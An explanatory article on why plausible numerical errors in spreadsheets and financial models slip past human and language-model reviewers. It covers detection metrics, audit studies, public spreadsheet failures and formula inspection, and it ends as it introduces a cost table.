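# Why plausible numerical errors slip past human and model reviewers

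## What a plausible numerical error is and how detection is measured

A plausible numerical error is a wrong figure whose size, sign and format match what a reviewer would expect. Such errors occur in budgets, forecasts, company accounts and any other document that relies on arithmetic.

In an invented example, a company forecasts next year's running costs in a spreadsheet. Five rows hold salaries (412,000), rent (96,000), marketing (54,000), software (38,000) and travel (27,000), and a formula adds them up. Somebody later inserts a sixth row for insurance, a new cost of 21,000, but the formula still adds only the first five. The sheet shows a total of 627,000 instead of 648,000. The finance manager remembers that the company spent 610,000 last year, allows 3% for inflation, arrives at about 628,000 and approves the forecast. A language model reads the same page and also approves it. The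 manager's estimate is little more than 1,000 from the wrong total and nearly 20,000 from the right one, so the correct figure would have drawn more questions.

A plausible numerical error is one that software doesn't flag and that looks reasonable to a reader. Many other errors are easier to notice. A program crashes, or a formula divides by zero and the spreadsheet displays an error code. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) separates errors that the application identifies from those that only a developer or user can identify. Some errors in the second group are still obvious, such as a headcount of minus four. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, call plausible errors silent, and argue that spreadsheet users have therefore missed the feedback that taught programmers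 to test their work.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. The insurance broker who sold the policy might spot the gap at once.

### Live models and static documents

A financial model is a set of calculations, usually in a spreadsheet, that turns assumptions into a forecast over time. The UK Department for Education's *Quality assurance framework* (2020) divides a model into inputs (data and assumptions), a processing part and outputs. In a spreadsheet, the processing part consists of formulas. For example, one cell might multiply units sold by price, and another might subtract costs from the result. A numerical error is a figure that was already wrong when the forecast was made, given what the model was supposed to calculate. A forecast can also miss because an assumption about the future proves poor, but that is a failure of forecasting rather than a numerical error.

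The most common kind of financial model, according to IBM's *What is financial modeling?*, links three statements. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over a period, the balance sheet shows what a company owns and owes on a given date, and the cash flow statement shows money coming in and going out. Profit on the income statement must match the profit at the start of the cash flow statement, closing cash must match the cash on the balance sheet, and assets must equal liabilities plus equity (the owners' share). In a model with these links, leaving out the insurance would raise profit, cash and equity by 21,000 each (ignoring tax), so the balance sheet would still balance.

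A live spreadsheet has its formulas in place, so when an input changes, the program recalculates everything that depends on it. Suppose someone types salaries as 421,000 instead of 412,000. Total costs rise by 9,000, profit falls by 9,000, and the statements remain consistent with one another. The wrong salary figure conflicts with the payroll record, which is kept elsewhere, but with nothing in the spreadsheet itself.

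In a static document, such as a PDF of an annual report or a table pasted into a chatbot, the numbers no longer update when one of them changes. If someone alters the printed salary figure, the printed total stays the same and the column no longer adds up. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the text of a report claims growth of 10.9% and a later table shows 5.7%. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) alters one figure at a time in the statements of 43 large US companies, which typically breaks a sum or a link between statements.

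A test on static documents largely measures whether a reviewer notices a contradiction. A wrong input in a live model may not create one, so a good score on the static test is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch such an error. Some static documents also lack the information a reader needs to judge them. Panda generated 1,942 altered sets but left 119 out of the scoring because the altered figure was not on the page.

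### Ways of checking a figure

In judgement-based review, a reader decides whether a figure or formula seems right without a calculation that settles it. The most thorough version is inspection, in which someone reads a model formula by formula, looking for errors. Aurigemma and Panko distinguish inspection from an audit, in which the auditor samples cases to form an opinion of how well a process is controlled and does not try to find every mistake.

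An expectation check compares a result with an independent estimate, such as the finance manager's 628,000. Auditors call this an analytical procedure. Under *AS 2305*, the standard on the subject from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, auditors build the estimate from "plausible relationships" among data, such as last year's figures or the ratio of salaries to staff. The estimate must also be precise enough to expose differences that might matter. For example, an estimate good to within 5% cannot reliably expose a total that is 3% short.

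In a computed check, a calculation or an exact comparison decides the outcome. In recomputation, for example, the reviewer works out a figure again from its inputs and compares the two results. Adding the six cost rows on a calculator gives 648,000, so the forecast fails the check. To check a whole spreadsheet model, a second person can build a shadow model separately and compare its outputs with the original's. *How to Review a Spreadsheet*, a guide from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, suggests this for spreadsheets where a wrong result would have serious consequences.

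Cross-footing checks whether totals that must agree actually do. If the cost forecast also had a column for each quarter, and the same row were missing from each quarterly total, the four quarterly totals would add up to 627,000, but the six row totals would add up to 648,000.

Neither of these computed checks would expose the mistyped salary, because both sides of the comparison use the wrong input. To catch it, a reviewer has to trace the figure back to its source, which requires provenance, a record of where each figure came from. That record is often missing. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, describes a spreadsheet that used rates from a second workbook. Users would open the second workbook, change its settings, copy the results across and close it, often without saving. Afterwards nobody could establish which assumptions the rates were based on.

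### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 figures, of which 10 are wrong, and flags 15.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct figures | 9 | 181 | 190 |
| Total | 15 | 185 | 200 |

The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of correct figures that the reviewer flags as wrong, here 9 of 190, or 4.7%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, here 6 of 15, or 40%. More than half of this reviewer's flags are false alarms, even with a false positive rate under 5%, because correct figures far outnumber wrong ones.

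F1 combines precision and detection rate in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything in a document with few errors, or by flagging only the one error they are sure of.

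Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of error detection. The reviewer in the table scores 93.5%, but someone who passed all 200 figures unread would score 95%. Accuracy also misleads when most test items contain errors. In Panda's full collection, 97.8% of the sets of statements contain an error, so a program that always answered "wrong" would be 97.8% accurate. Panda therefore also reports the false positive rate on unaltered statements, and tests language models on a smaller sample with 43 clean sets and 62 altered ones. This sample is still small. By the Wilson formula, which Panda uses for margins of error, zero false positives on 43 clean sets is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

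Studies also differ in what they count as a detection. Panda's basic detection score requires only a yes or no for a whole set of statements. He et al. count a detection only if the model extracts the faulty sentence and names the right type of error, which is much harder. The same 60% score in both studies would therefore not mean that the reviewers were equally good.

### Where the list of errors comes from

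Calculating a detection rate requires knowing the total number of errors, including those nobody found. For a spreadsheet in real use, this is usually impossible. A reviewer who reports twelve errors in a company's budget may have found all of them or only a third.

Sometimes nobody can say what would count as an error. Pryor reviewed a spreadsheet model in an industry where capital allowances (tax relief on investment) mattered a great deal, and asked how the model was meant to handle them, but nobody was prepared to say. The developer had received only an undocumented spreadsheet to imitate, which turned out to have come from a competitor under dubious circumstances.

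Experimenters often avoid the problem by planting errors themselves, so they know where the errors are. Panda's program picks a line, raises or lowers its value by 0.5% to 20%, and records the old and new figures. He et al. found no public collection of faulty financial documents, so they had the language model GPT-4o write errors into 973 mostly Chinese documents, following patterns that finance experts had seen in practice. GPT-4o then screened the results, and five experts made the final selection. GPT-4o also scored highest among the models tested, but its role in creating the test is a reason for some caution about its lead.

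The answer key lists only the planted errors, so a reviewer who finds an error that was already in the original document is marked as raising a false alarm. To limit this, Panda discarded companies whose own figures did not reconcile. Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. Some of Panda's altered values had stray decimals, such as 534.66 million in a statement otherwise in whole millions. Such a figure is not a plausible error, because its format reveals the alteration. When Panda rounded the altered values to match their surroundings, the detection rate of the one model that had raised no false alarms fell from 100% to 79%.

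Drawing on experience in software engineering, Aurigemma and Panko object that people plant faults that are easy to define, and that these look different from natural errors, the ones people make while doing real work. They separate planning errors, where the builder has the wrong idea of what to calculate, from execution errors, where the builder has the right idea but enters it incorrectly. The cell in the insurance case looks the same whether the builder meant to include the row, which would make it an execution error, or thought insurance belonged in another budget, which would make it a planning error.

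The researchers instead collected natural errors from a task with a known answer. Business students built a two-year income forecast for a maker of slow cookers from a written description that allowed only one solution, so the researchers could list every departure from it. More than four in five of the errors they analysed were planning errors. The mistakes were real, but this method also gives up some realism because the students were not professionals and their forecast models were small.

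When no answer key exists, two independent reviewers can provide a rough estimate of the total number of errors. Say one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of what the first caught, which suggests that the second reviewer's 15 are about half of all the errors. The total would then be about 30, and since the two reviewers found 25 between them, perhaps five remain. This assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. If both reviewers tend to miss the plausible ones, the estimate will be too low.

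### Why small error rates matter

The cell error rate is the share of spreadsheet cells in which someone made an error. It excludes cells that are wrong only because they use a wrong value from elsewhere, so a faulty cost total counts as one error even if it makes many profit and cash figures wrong.

This rate can be low while the chance of a wrong final result is high. If each cell has a probability p of containing an error, it has a probability 1 − p of being right. If errors strike independently, all n cells are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is

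1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. For n = 25, it is 22%. To have a 95% chance that 100 cells are all correct, p would have to be no more than about one error in 2,000 cells. Measured rates are far higher, mostly a few per cent, which is why Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, can say both that errors are rare per cell and that a large spreadsheet very probably has a wrong bottom line.

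Pryor sets n to the number of unique formulas, because a builder who writes one formula and copies it across 500 cells has had one main opportunity to get it wrong. One workbook she reviewed had 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas, and at p = 1% that still gives a 94% chance of at least one error. Bregar (2008), in *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models*, applies the same equation to the chain of cells leading to a single result, but objects to using the same p for every cell. Bregar lays out one calculation in two ways, as five cells or as nine. The five-cell version puts most of the calculation into one dense formula, where a slip is more likely, yet a flat p of 1% gives it the lower chance of error (4.9% against 8.6%).

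Review lowers p, the error rate per cell, but does not bring it to zero. If a reviewer finds and corrects 60% of the errors in a 100-cell model with an initial error rate of 1%, the rate falls to 0.4%, and the chance that at least one error remains is still about 33%. This calculation assumes the reviewer is equally likely to find each error.

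## What has been found in working financial models

Panko averages 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own, and finds a cell error rate of 3.9%. Programmers have similar error rates, with faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of industrial code inspections that he cites. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists spreadsheet error rates from 1.1%, for MBA students with plenty of spreadsheet experience on a deliberately simple task, to 21%, where the researchers counted mistakes before people had a chance to correct them.

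Working models are usually larger than laboratory ones, and their users correct some of the errors as they go, so the laboratory error rate may not apply to them. The real rate has been hard to measure. In the early field audits that Panko lists, auditors reported errors in only 24% of spreadsheets, but most of the sample was 273 small-business tax spreadsheets, in which UK tax inspectors reported an error only if it meant that more tax was due. In newer audits, Panko found that an average of 94% of spreadsheets and 5.2% of cells had errors.

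*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined the basis for the 5.2% error rate. That rate is based on 43 spreadsheets, 30 of which came from one consultancy that audited models for project finance. The consultancy's rate of 6.9% was the share of unique formulas about which an auditor had raised an issue on the first version. The builders then revised the models six times on average before finishing them. The other 13 spreadsheets average about 1.3%.

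### An audit of 50 spreadsheets

The same three researchers, Powell, Baker and Lawson of the Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth College, ran a better-documented audit. Their paper *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008) describes how they trained business and engineering students and recent graduates for about ten hours each, then had them examine 50 spreadsheets already in use. The auditors ran two checking programs and read every formula the programs had not already led them to, which took a little over three hours per spreadsheet on average.

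The auditors found 483 separate errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets and none in the other three. Because builders copy formulas, these errors affected 4,855 cells, or 1.79% of the 270,722 formula cells in the sample.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Separate errors | Cells affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | Someone typed a number into a formula instead of giving it its own input cell | 182 | 2,111 |
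| Reference | A formula points to the wrong cell or cells | 159 | 1,074 |
| Logic | A formula calculates the wrong thing | 106 | 1,389 |
| Copy/paste | Someone misused copy and paste, so a formula is wrong | 17 | 206 |
| Omission | A formula leaves out a factor, for instance because an input cell is blank | 13 | 65 |
| Data input | An input value is wrong | 6 | 10 |
| Total | | 483 | 4,855 |

Hard-coding a number in a formula is not clearly an error. If somebody types in a tax rate of 25%, the result stays right until the rate changes. Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, point out that the 1.79% error rate includes poor practice of this sort, and that it falls to 0.87% if only wrong results count. The Dartmouth researchers quote the two figures as a range, 0.8% to 1.8%.

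Even the 0.87% may be too low. The auditors had no access to the people who built the spreadsheets, and they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula when they could not be sure it was wrong. If they found only half of the wrong results, the real rate would be about 1.7%.

Comparing these findings with the laboratory's 3.9% is also unreliable because the rates may be calculated on different bases. Louise Pryor asks whether published rates are percentages of all cells, of formula cells or of unique formulas. Ten copies of one bad formula count as ten errors in the Dartmouth cell count, but as one in a count of unique formulas.

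### How far the errors moved the results

A wrong cell may matter a great deal or not at all. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) audited another 25 spreadsheets to find out how much the errors mattered, and this time they could question the developers. Five organisations each found five volunteers, who supplied one spreadsheet apiece. The researchers asked for spreadsheets that were less than a year old and that the developer understood well.

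Each developer first filled in a survey about the spreadsheet's purpose and design. Two researchers then audited the spreadsheet independently and pooled their results. They went through every issue with the developer and classed it as an error, a poor practice or no error. Then they corrected each error separately and recorded the resulting change in the most important cell that depended on it. They mostly ignored hard-coding this time, unless the typed-in numbers contradicted each other.

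| Organisation | Issues raised | Confirmed errors | Errors that changed a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very large company) | 79 | 17 | 8 |
| 2 (very large company) | 122 | 23 | 17 |
| 3 (consulting company) | 60 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 (college) | 115 | 70 | 41 |
| 5 (small consulting company) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 381 | 117 | 70 |

Fewer than a third of the issues turned out to be errors, and 47 of the 117 errors had no effect on any result. Often the formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Such a formula gives the right result only as long as the two values stay equal.

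The other 70 errors did change a result. In four cases the original value was zero, so no percentage change could be calculated. Of the remaining 66, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. In dollar terms, 24 of 58 errors came to less than $10,000, and the largest came to $110,543,305. Powell and colleagues suspect that developers are good at catching errors in the results they care about and leave the minor ones alone.

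The errors were also unevenly spread. Two spreadsheets at the college held 66 of the 117. The small consulting company's spreadsheets had none, and the researchers called them "works of art". As far as the researchers could tell, people did not take more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets in the sample scheduled shifts for a medical practice, where the worst result of a mistake would have been an awkward rota. A major financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions on spreadsheets that the researchers found error-prone and hard to understand.

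The text of the study at one point gives the number of errors as 177. This is a misprint for 117, which is the sum of 47 and 70 and the total in the study's table. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) repeats the misprint, stating that there were 177 errors and that 79 of them had an effect, directly above a copy of the table with totals of 117 and 70. Croll chaired the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), which studies this kind of mistake.

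He also gave 16 spreadsheets out of 20 as 75% instead of 80%. He therefore used 25% as the share without errors when he calculated the odds of an organisation producing five clean spreadsheets by chance, and got about 1 in 1,000. With the correct share of 20%, the odds are about 1 in 3,000. His conclusion that the small consulting company was unusual still holds. Anyone with a calculator could have caught either slip.

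### What the auditors could not see

Only 6 of the 483 errors found in the first Dartmouth audit were wrong inputs, but this does not show that wrong inputs are rare, because auditors can seldom detect them. Powell and colleagues say that most spreadsheets don't document their data and that there is no practical way to check it. Even the original developer would struggle. An auditor who sees salaries of 421,000 in a cell, and has no payroll record, has no basis for questioning the figure.

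However, in interviews summarised in a review by Powell and colleagues, 45 managers who work with spreadsheets mentioned inaccurate data more often than any other error.

Auditing the spreadsheets also could not reveal errors of formulation, where the builder sets out to calculate the wrong thing. The auditors knew this in advance and thought such errors might be the most consequential of all. Talking to the developer helps when a formula doesn't do what the developer intended, but much less when the intention was wrong, because the developer's explanation will match the spreadsheet and the auditors will probably record "no error". If professionals make planning errors anywhere near as often as Aurigemma and Panko's students did, the count of 117 omits many errors.

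### Failures that became public

EuSpRIG keeps a list of spreadsheet disasters from press reports, which it calls horror stories. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) combined 101 cases from this list with 28 from mid-2024 to 2026, then removed duplicates and doubtful entries. ChatGPT proposed a first grouping. The two researchers then went through the cases by hand, moved the ones it had misplaced and refined the categories, assigning each case to one of twelve.

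Formula and logic errors are the largest category, with 35 of the 121 cases. Data entry errors account for 19 and data handling errors, such as a bad paste or a partial sort, for 17. These three categories make up 71 cases and occur in every period since 1995. Hidden or embedded data accounts for 12 cases, governance failures for 10, size limits and format conversions for 6, deliberate manipulation for 6 and poor design for 5. Another 5 cases are unclassified, 3 involve sending someone the wrong file, 2 involve broken links and 1 is a cyberattack. In 32 of the 121 cases, every figure may have been correct. For example, the Northern Irish police published a spreadsheet containing the names of all their staff.

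Thorne and Collins recommend reconciling totals, but their own counts don't quite reconcile. They start with 129 cases and set aside ten, which leaves 119, not the 121 they give, and they describe only seven of the ten. They mention three unclassified cases, but their table has five. These discrepancies hardly affect the broad proportions.

Data entry accounts for 16% of the public failures but about 1% of the separate errors in the Dartmouth audit. The two samples are too different for a strict comparison, but one would expect such a gap if auditors can't check inputs and outsiders sometimes can.

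Thorne and Collins report how some of the errors came to light, but do not tally the ways. At the bank Allfirst, a trader hid $691 million in losses for four years, until someone noticed that reconciliations had stopped. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com sent a customer A$10.5 million because an account number had been entered in the payment field. Nobody compared the payment with the refund due, so the mistake went undiscovered for seven months. In Edinburgh, an error remained in a hospital's ventilation design spreadsheet for eight years before its consequences became visible, and the finished building needed £16 million of further work. These few cases can't establish which method of checking works best, but at Allfirst and Crypto.com the missing step was a comparison with a record outside the spreadsheet.

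### Three cases

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that countries grow much more slowly when their public debt is above 90% of GDP. Governments cited the result to justify austerity. An averaging formula in their spreadsheet stopped short of the full data and left out five countries. An average over too few countries still looks like an ordinary growth rate, and readers of the published result could not see the formula.

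The error surfaced about three years later, when Thomas Herndon, a student, and two colleagues obtained the spreadsheet and checked the calculation. Thorne and Collins mention no one else checking the file before then. They also note that the omission was one of several disputed points in the paper's methods, so the formula is not the whole case against the finding.

The official findings on the JPMorgan case don't support the common account that a spreadsheet lost $6 billion. In 2012 the bank's chief investment office held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The bank measured the risk partly by value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, barring unusually bad outcomes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, the bank changed its value-at-risk model during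 the period of the losses.

A formula in the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved the formula's result and made the measured risk too low. The lower figure was still believable, and reviewers could attribute the drop to the change of model, since a new model is expected to produce different numbers.

According to CFO's account of the bank's own inquiry, a risk committee approved the model, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. A US Senate subcommittee also investigated. The passages quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* describe an analyst who worked for the traders, had never built a value-at-risk model and was under pressure to finish. Parts of the model were untested, and someone had to load the trading data by hand every day.

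The formula error, which made the trades look safer than they were, became public in January 2013 in the report of the bank's inquiry, long after the trades had gone wrong. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the inquiry assigned only "a portion of the blame" to the spreadsheet. The trades lost $6.2 billion, according to the Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Carl Levin, told reporters that the trading operation had "piled on risk, ignored limits on risk-taking, hid losses" (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

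In the most recent of the three cases, from 2026, California sent Sutter County about $105 million in education funding instead of the roughly $25 million it owed, because a single row had shifted in the Excel file used to distribute the money. Any checks the state applied failed to stop the payment. The county noticed the overpayment and returned the extra $80 million.

To the sender, $105 million may have looked like a normal payment to a county on a state-wide list. If the shift only moved amounts from one recipient to another, the grand total would also have been correct, so adding up the column would not have revealed the error. The error was hard to miss in Sutter County because the amount was four times the expected sum.

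### Errors nobody found and failures nobody published

Every count of errors in working spreadsheets includes only the errors that somebody noticed. In the second Dartmouth study, the overlap between the two auditors' lists could have given a rough estimate of how many errors both had missed, but Powell and colleagues pooled the lists and published only the totals.

Bradley and McDaid propose a different estimate for spreadsheets too large to read in full. The reviewer guesses the error rate, then updates the guess while reading. In their example, a reviewer facing 900 formula cells expects 20% to contain errors, with about as much confidence as if 2 of 10 cells had already proved wrong. The reviewer then reads 20 cells and finds 2 errors. Combining the initial guess with this sample gives 4 errors in 30 cells, so the estimate drops to 13%, or roughly 117 errors in the 880 unread cells.

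The starting belief is a beta distribution with parameters α = 2 and β = 8. After x errors in n cells, the expected error rate is (α + x) / (α + β + n). The method assumes that errors in unique formulas are independent and that the reviewer judges each cell correctly. It can therefore estimate errors in cells that nobody has read, but it does not account for plausible errors in cells that the reviewer read and passed.

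The way spreadsheets are selected can raise or lower the error rates found. Pryor points out that an organisation may send auditors the spreadsheets it already suspects, or those it relies on most and has therefore checked most closely. The developers in the 25-spreadsheet study were volunteers, and developers who are embarrassed by their work may be less likely to volunteer. The researchers also asked for models without complex program code or broken links to other files, which probably excluded some of the worst models.

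The EuSpRIG collection is more selective, because it includes a case only if someone found the error, traced it to a spreadsheet and made it public. Nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use over the same years, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the collection. It has 16 cases from 1995 to 2009 and 42 from 2020 to 2026, but it is hard to infer a trend from these counts because Thorne and Collins went looking for recent cases to add.

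Errors big enough to attract attention are also more likely to pass through the filter. If California had overpaid Sutter County by 3%, or $750,000, the county might well have accepted the money without checking.

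## The view that expert judgement is the best detector

Sutter County's staff could tell that California had overpaid because they knew roughly how much the county should get. People who favour judgement-based review have this kind of knowledge in mind. Their best argument is that a model can do every sum correctly and still calculate the wrong thing. Suppose the person who built the cost forecast didn't know about the new insurance policy, so the sheet has no insurance row. The five rows add up to 627,000, a calculator gives the same total, and every figure matches its source. The total is still 21,000 too low, and only someone who knows that the company has bought insurance can notice.

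If a formula calculates tax on revenue instead of profit, anyone who recalculates it as written will get the same wrong answer, but a reader who knows how the tax works can see the error without calculating anything.

Software engineers and auditors both have procedures that rely on expert judgement to find errors. Software engineers read code line by line, and Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii wants spreadsheet builders to do the same. Auditors compare reported figures with the figures they expected.

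### Reading every formula

Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, arrives at inspection, which means reading all the formulas, mostly by ruling out the alternatives. Colleagues often look over each other's spreadsheets to see whether the results seem reasonable. Panko thinks this is a good start, but he knows of no evidence that it removes many errors or catches the most serious ones. Programmers test software by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs, which works if the tester knows what the output should be. For most spreadsheets nobody knows, because the calculation hasn't been done anywhere else. A separate mathematical model could supply the answers, but people make mistakes in those too. That leaves inspection, which people can do with fairly little training.

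Michael Fagan developed the procedure at IBM in the 1970s, for computer code. It has seven steps:

1. Planning. A moderator prepares the materials, finds the participants and schedules the meetings.
2. Overview meeting. The team learns what the module (a section small enough to inspect in one go) is for and how it works.
3. Preparation. Each inspector studies the module alone. Fagan meant this step only for understanding it, but many later versions have inspectors look for errors too.
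4. Inspection meeting. The team goes through the module together to find errors. One member paraphrases the logic and another may record the errors. They don't discuss how to fix them.
5. Process improvement. The team reports the time it spent, the errors it found and how serious they were, so that the firm can adjust its rules.
6. Rework. Someone corrects the errors.
7. Follow-up. Someone checks the corrections.

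The overview meeting matters because inspectors can't tell from a formula alone what its builder was supposed to calculate. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko argues that inspectors need a thorough explanation of a spreadsheet's logic before they begin, and complains that studies of working spreadsheets usually omit it. But the explanation tends to come from the developer, who will pass on any misunderstanding and may not notice what is missing, so at least one inspector needs to know the subject independently.

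Inspectors have to go slowly. In software, the usual limits are two hours at a time and 100 to 200 lines of code an hour, so teams have to divide large programs into pieces. Panko later put the limit for individual reading at about an hour, because attention fades. In one set of industrial figures he cites, inspectors reported errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 lines an hour, and 0.8% at 750. In another set, teams of four found errors in 2.8% of lines and teams of three in 1.8%.

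These figures suggest that reviewers find fewer errors when they work quickly or in small teams, but they don't prove it. Nobody knows how many errors the code contained, and firms may have assigned more people and more time to the code they trusted least.

### What readers find in experiments

Planting errors avoids this problem. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 undergraduates in information systems a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students first read it alone, then met in teams of three to read it again. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in teams. The improvement came mainly from errors that individuals had trouble spotting.

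In the meetings, each team only combined the errors its members had already found, and one team left one out. The gain came from having three readers, and Panko asks whether the meeting is necessary. If teammates had missed errors independently, their combined lists would have included about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³), so they must often have missed the same ones.

The students had to keep reading for 45 minutes even if they thought they had finished. In *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (2006) adds a result he had left out of the original paper, from another group who could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They stopped after 32 minutes on average and found only 52% of the errors. This is better evidence for slow reading than the industrial figures.

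Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, tested whether a spreadsheet's appearance affects which errors people find. They had 113 MBA students search a one-page spreadsheet for eight planted errors. Four groups had ordinary versions, on paper or on screen, with or without access to the formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

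The students found about half of the errors. Those with printed sheets found more than those with only a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers.

This last finding seems to count against inspection, which consists of reading formulas, though it may reflect the task more than the method. A careful reader can often tell from the numbers alone that a total on a single page is wrong, but this is much harder in a model with hundreds of formulas. Some students may also have paid little attention to the formulas they were given.

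In a 2006 experiment by Howe and Simkin, which Powell and colleagues summarise, readers found 67% of the planted errors. Howe and Simkin also looked for demographic factors that might explain why some people are better at finding errors than others. The only general conclusion Powell and colleagues could draw from the analysis was that formula errors are harder to find than other types.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) reports that 982 participants across eight experiments found 63% of the planted errors. Panko's later count, which covers nine experiments and more than 1,000 participants, gives 60%.

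The agreement between experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers often reused the same task. Panko based his 1999 spreadsheet on one from an earlier experiment by Galletta. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), Panko's version had eight planted errors and only about 20 unique formulas, which is an unusually high proportion of errors. Readers who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. Reviewers probably find a smaller share of the mistakes in a working model with one per hundred formulas, where most of what they read is correct.

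### Errors of planning and omission

The case for judgement rests on one kind of error, the correct calculation of the wrong thing. Aurigemma and Panko tested readers on natural errors that business students had made in the slow-cooker forecast. Each reader got one spreadsheet and was told only that it might or might not be correct. Readers found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), close to the rates for planted errors, but only 48% of the planning errors.

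A reader who misses half of the planning errors is not a reliable detector. Defenders of inspection can answer that the realistic alternative was worse, because the two checking programs in the same study found almost none of these errors. They can also point to an audit of a large capital budgeting spreadsheet at the telephone company NYNEX. A team of three inspected each of its six main modules, starting with an explanation from the developer. Most of the errors they found were logic errors, but there was no answer key, so nobody can say how many such errors the teams missed.

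Omissions are even harder to detect. Teo and Lee-Partridge, whose experiments Powell and colleagues also summarise, found that students detected mechanical errors such as typing slips most easily, then logic errors, then omissions. This makes sense because a reader checking a sheet formula by formula has nothing to look at where a missing insurance row should be, and needs a list of what should be there to notice the gap.

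### Would professionals do better?

Most of these readers were students, but the view is about experts. Panko himself worries that spreadsheet research could become "the science of sophomores". Powell and colleagues point out that people who develop spreadsheets at work know the business and are likely to be more experienced and motivated than students.

The limited evidence on professionals only partly supports this view. In Galletta's 1993 experiment, readers found 56% of the errors on average. Certified public accountants found slightly more than MBA students, so knowing accounting seems to have helped a little. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more errors. In a survey by Purser and Chadwick, however, experienced users found a much higher percentage of errors than novices. After the researchers gave both groups a list of error types to look for, participants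 reported more bad practices but found fewer wrong numbers.

Anderson tested experienced spreadsheet developers on 14 errors of varying difficulty. Half of the errors each got past more than 60% of the developers, and three got past more than 90%. Even the simplest errors got past more than 40%, and nobody found all 14. Panko also cites experiments in which inspectors working alone found only 20% to 40% of the defects in computer code.

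None of this quite tests the strongest version of the view. A certified accountant who reads a researcher's invented spreadsheet knows accounting, but doesn't know last year's budget or which contracts the company signed in March. Someone reviewing a model of their own business does know such things, which may help them a great deal in finding planning errors and omissions. Measuring how much it helps would require an experiment that compares these insiders with equally skilled outsiders.

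### Reviewers who think they have finished

The students who stopped after 32 minutes believed they had done all they could, but they had found about half of the errors. In Panko's 1999 experiment, people were also overconfident when they inspected alone. If reviewers can't tell a thorough review from a poor one, their approval is weaker evidence that the numbers are right than it seems.

Other experiments suggest that confidence has little to do with the risk of error. Panko's *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* describes one in which Reithel, Nichols and Robinson showed people two small and two large spreadsheets, with one of each size neatly formatted. People had only modest confidence in three of them and much more in the large, neat one, even though a large spreadsheet has more places for an error and neat formatting doesn't make errors less likely.

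Warning people that errors are common does not reduce errors much. In *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko told some of his students, before they built a spreadsheet, what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same task. Their confidence fell, but their error rate fell only very slightly. A similar experiment by Goo reduced confidence somewhat and produced no statistically significant change in errors.

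Panko suspects that catching errors makes reviewers more overconfident. They remember the errors they find but don't learn about the ones they miss, so partial success feels like proof of skill.

Supporters of inspection reply that Fagan's rules require several people to read every formula, including the ones that look safe, for a fixed time and record what they find, so the method doesn't rely on how reviewers feel. If the inspectors keep separate lists, the overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain, which is a better guide than anyone's confidence. Panko complains that none of the published inspections of working spreadsheets did this. The reply is a good defence of inspection as Fagan designed it, but it doesn't apply to a finance manager who signs off a total because it looks reasonable.

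### The cost of careful reading

Careful reading is slow. Panko's students needed about 45 minutes for 20 unique formulas. At that pace, one person would need nearly 11 hours to read the workbook Pryor reviewed, which had 284 unique formulas, and a team of three would need 32 hours between them. Meetings could easily double the team's total.

The table compares these hours with the benefit. It assumes that 1% of the formulas contain an error, that errors are independent and equally easy to find, and that readers do as well as Panko's students did.

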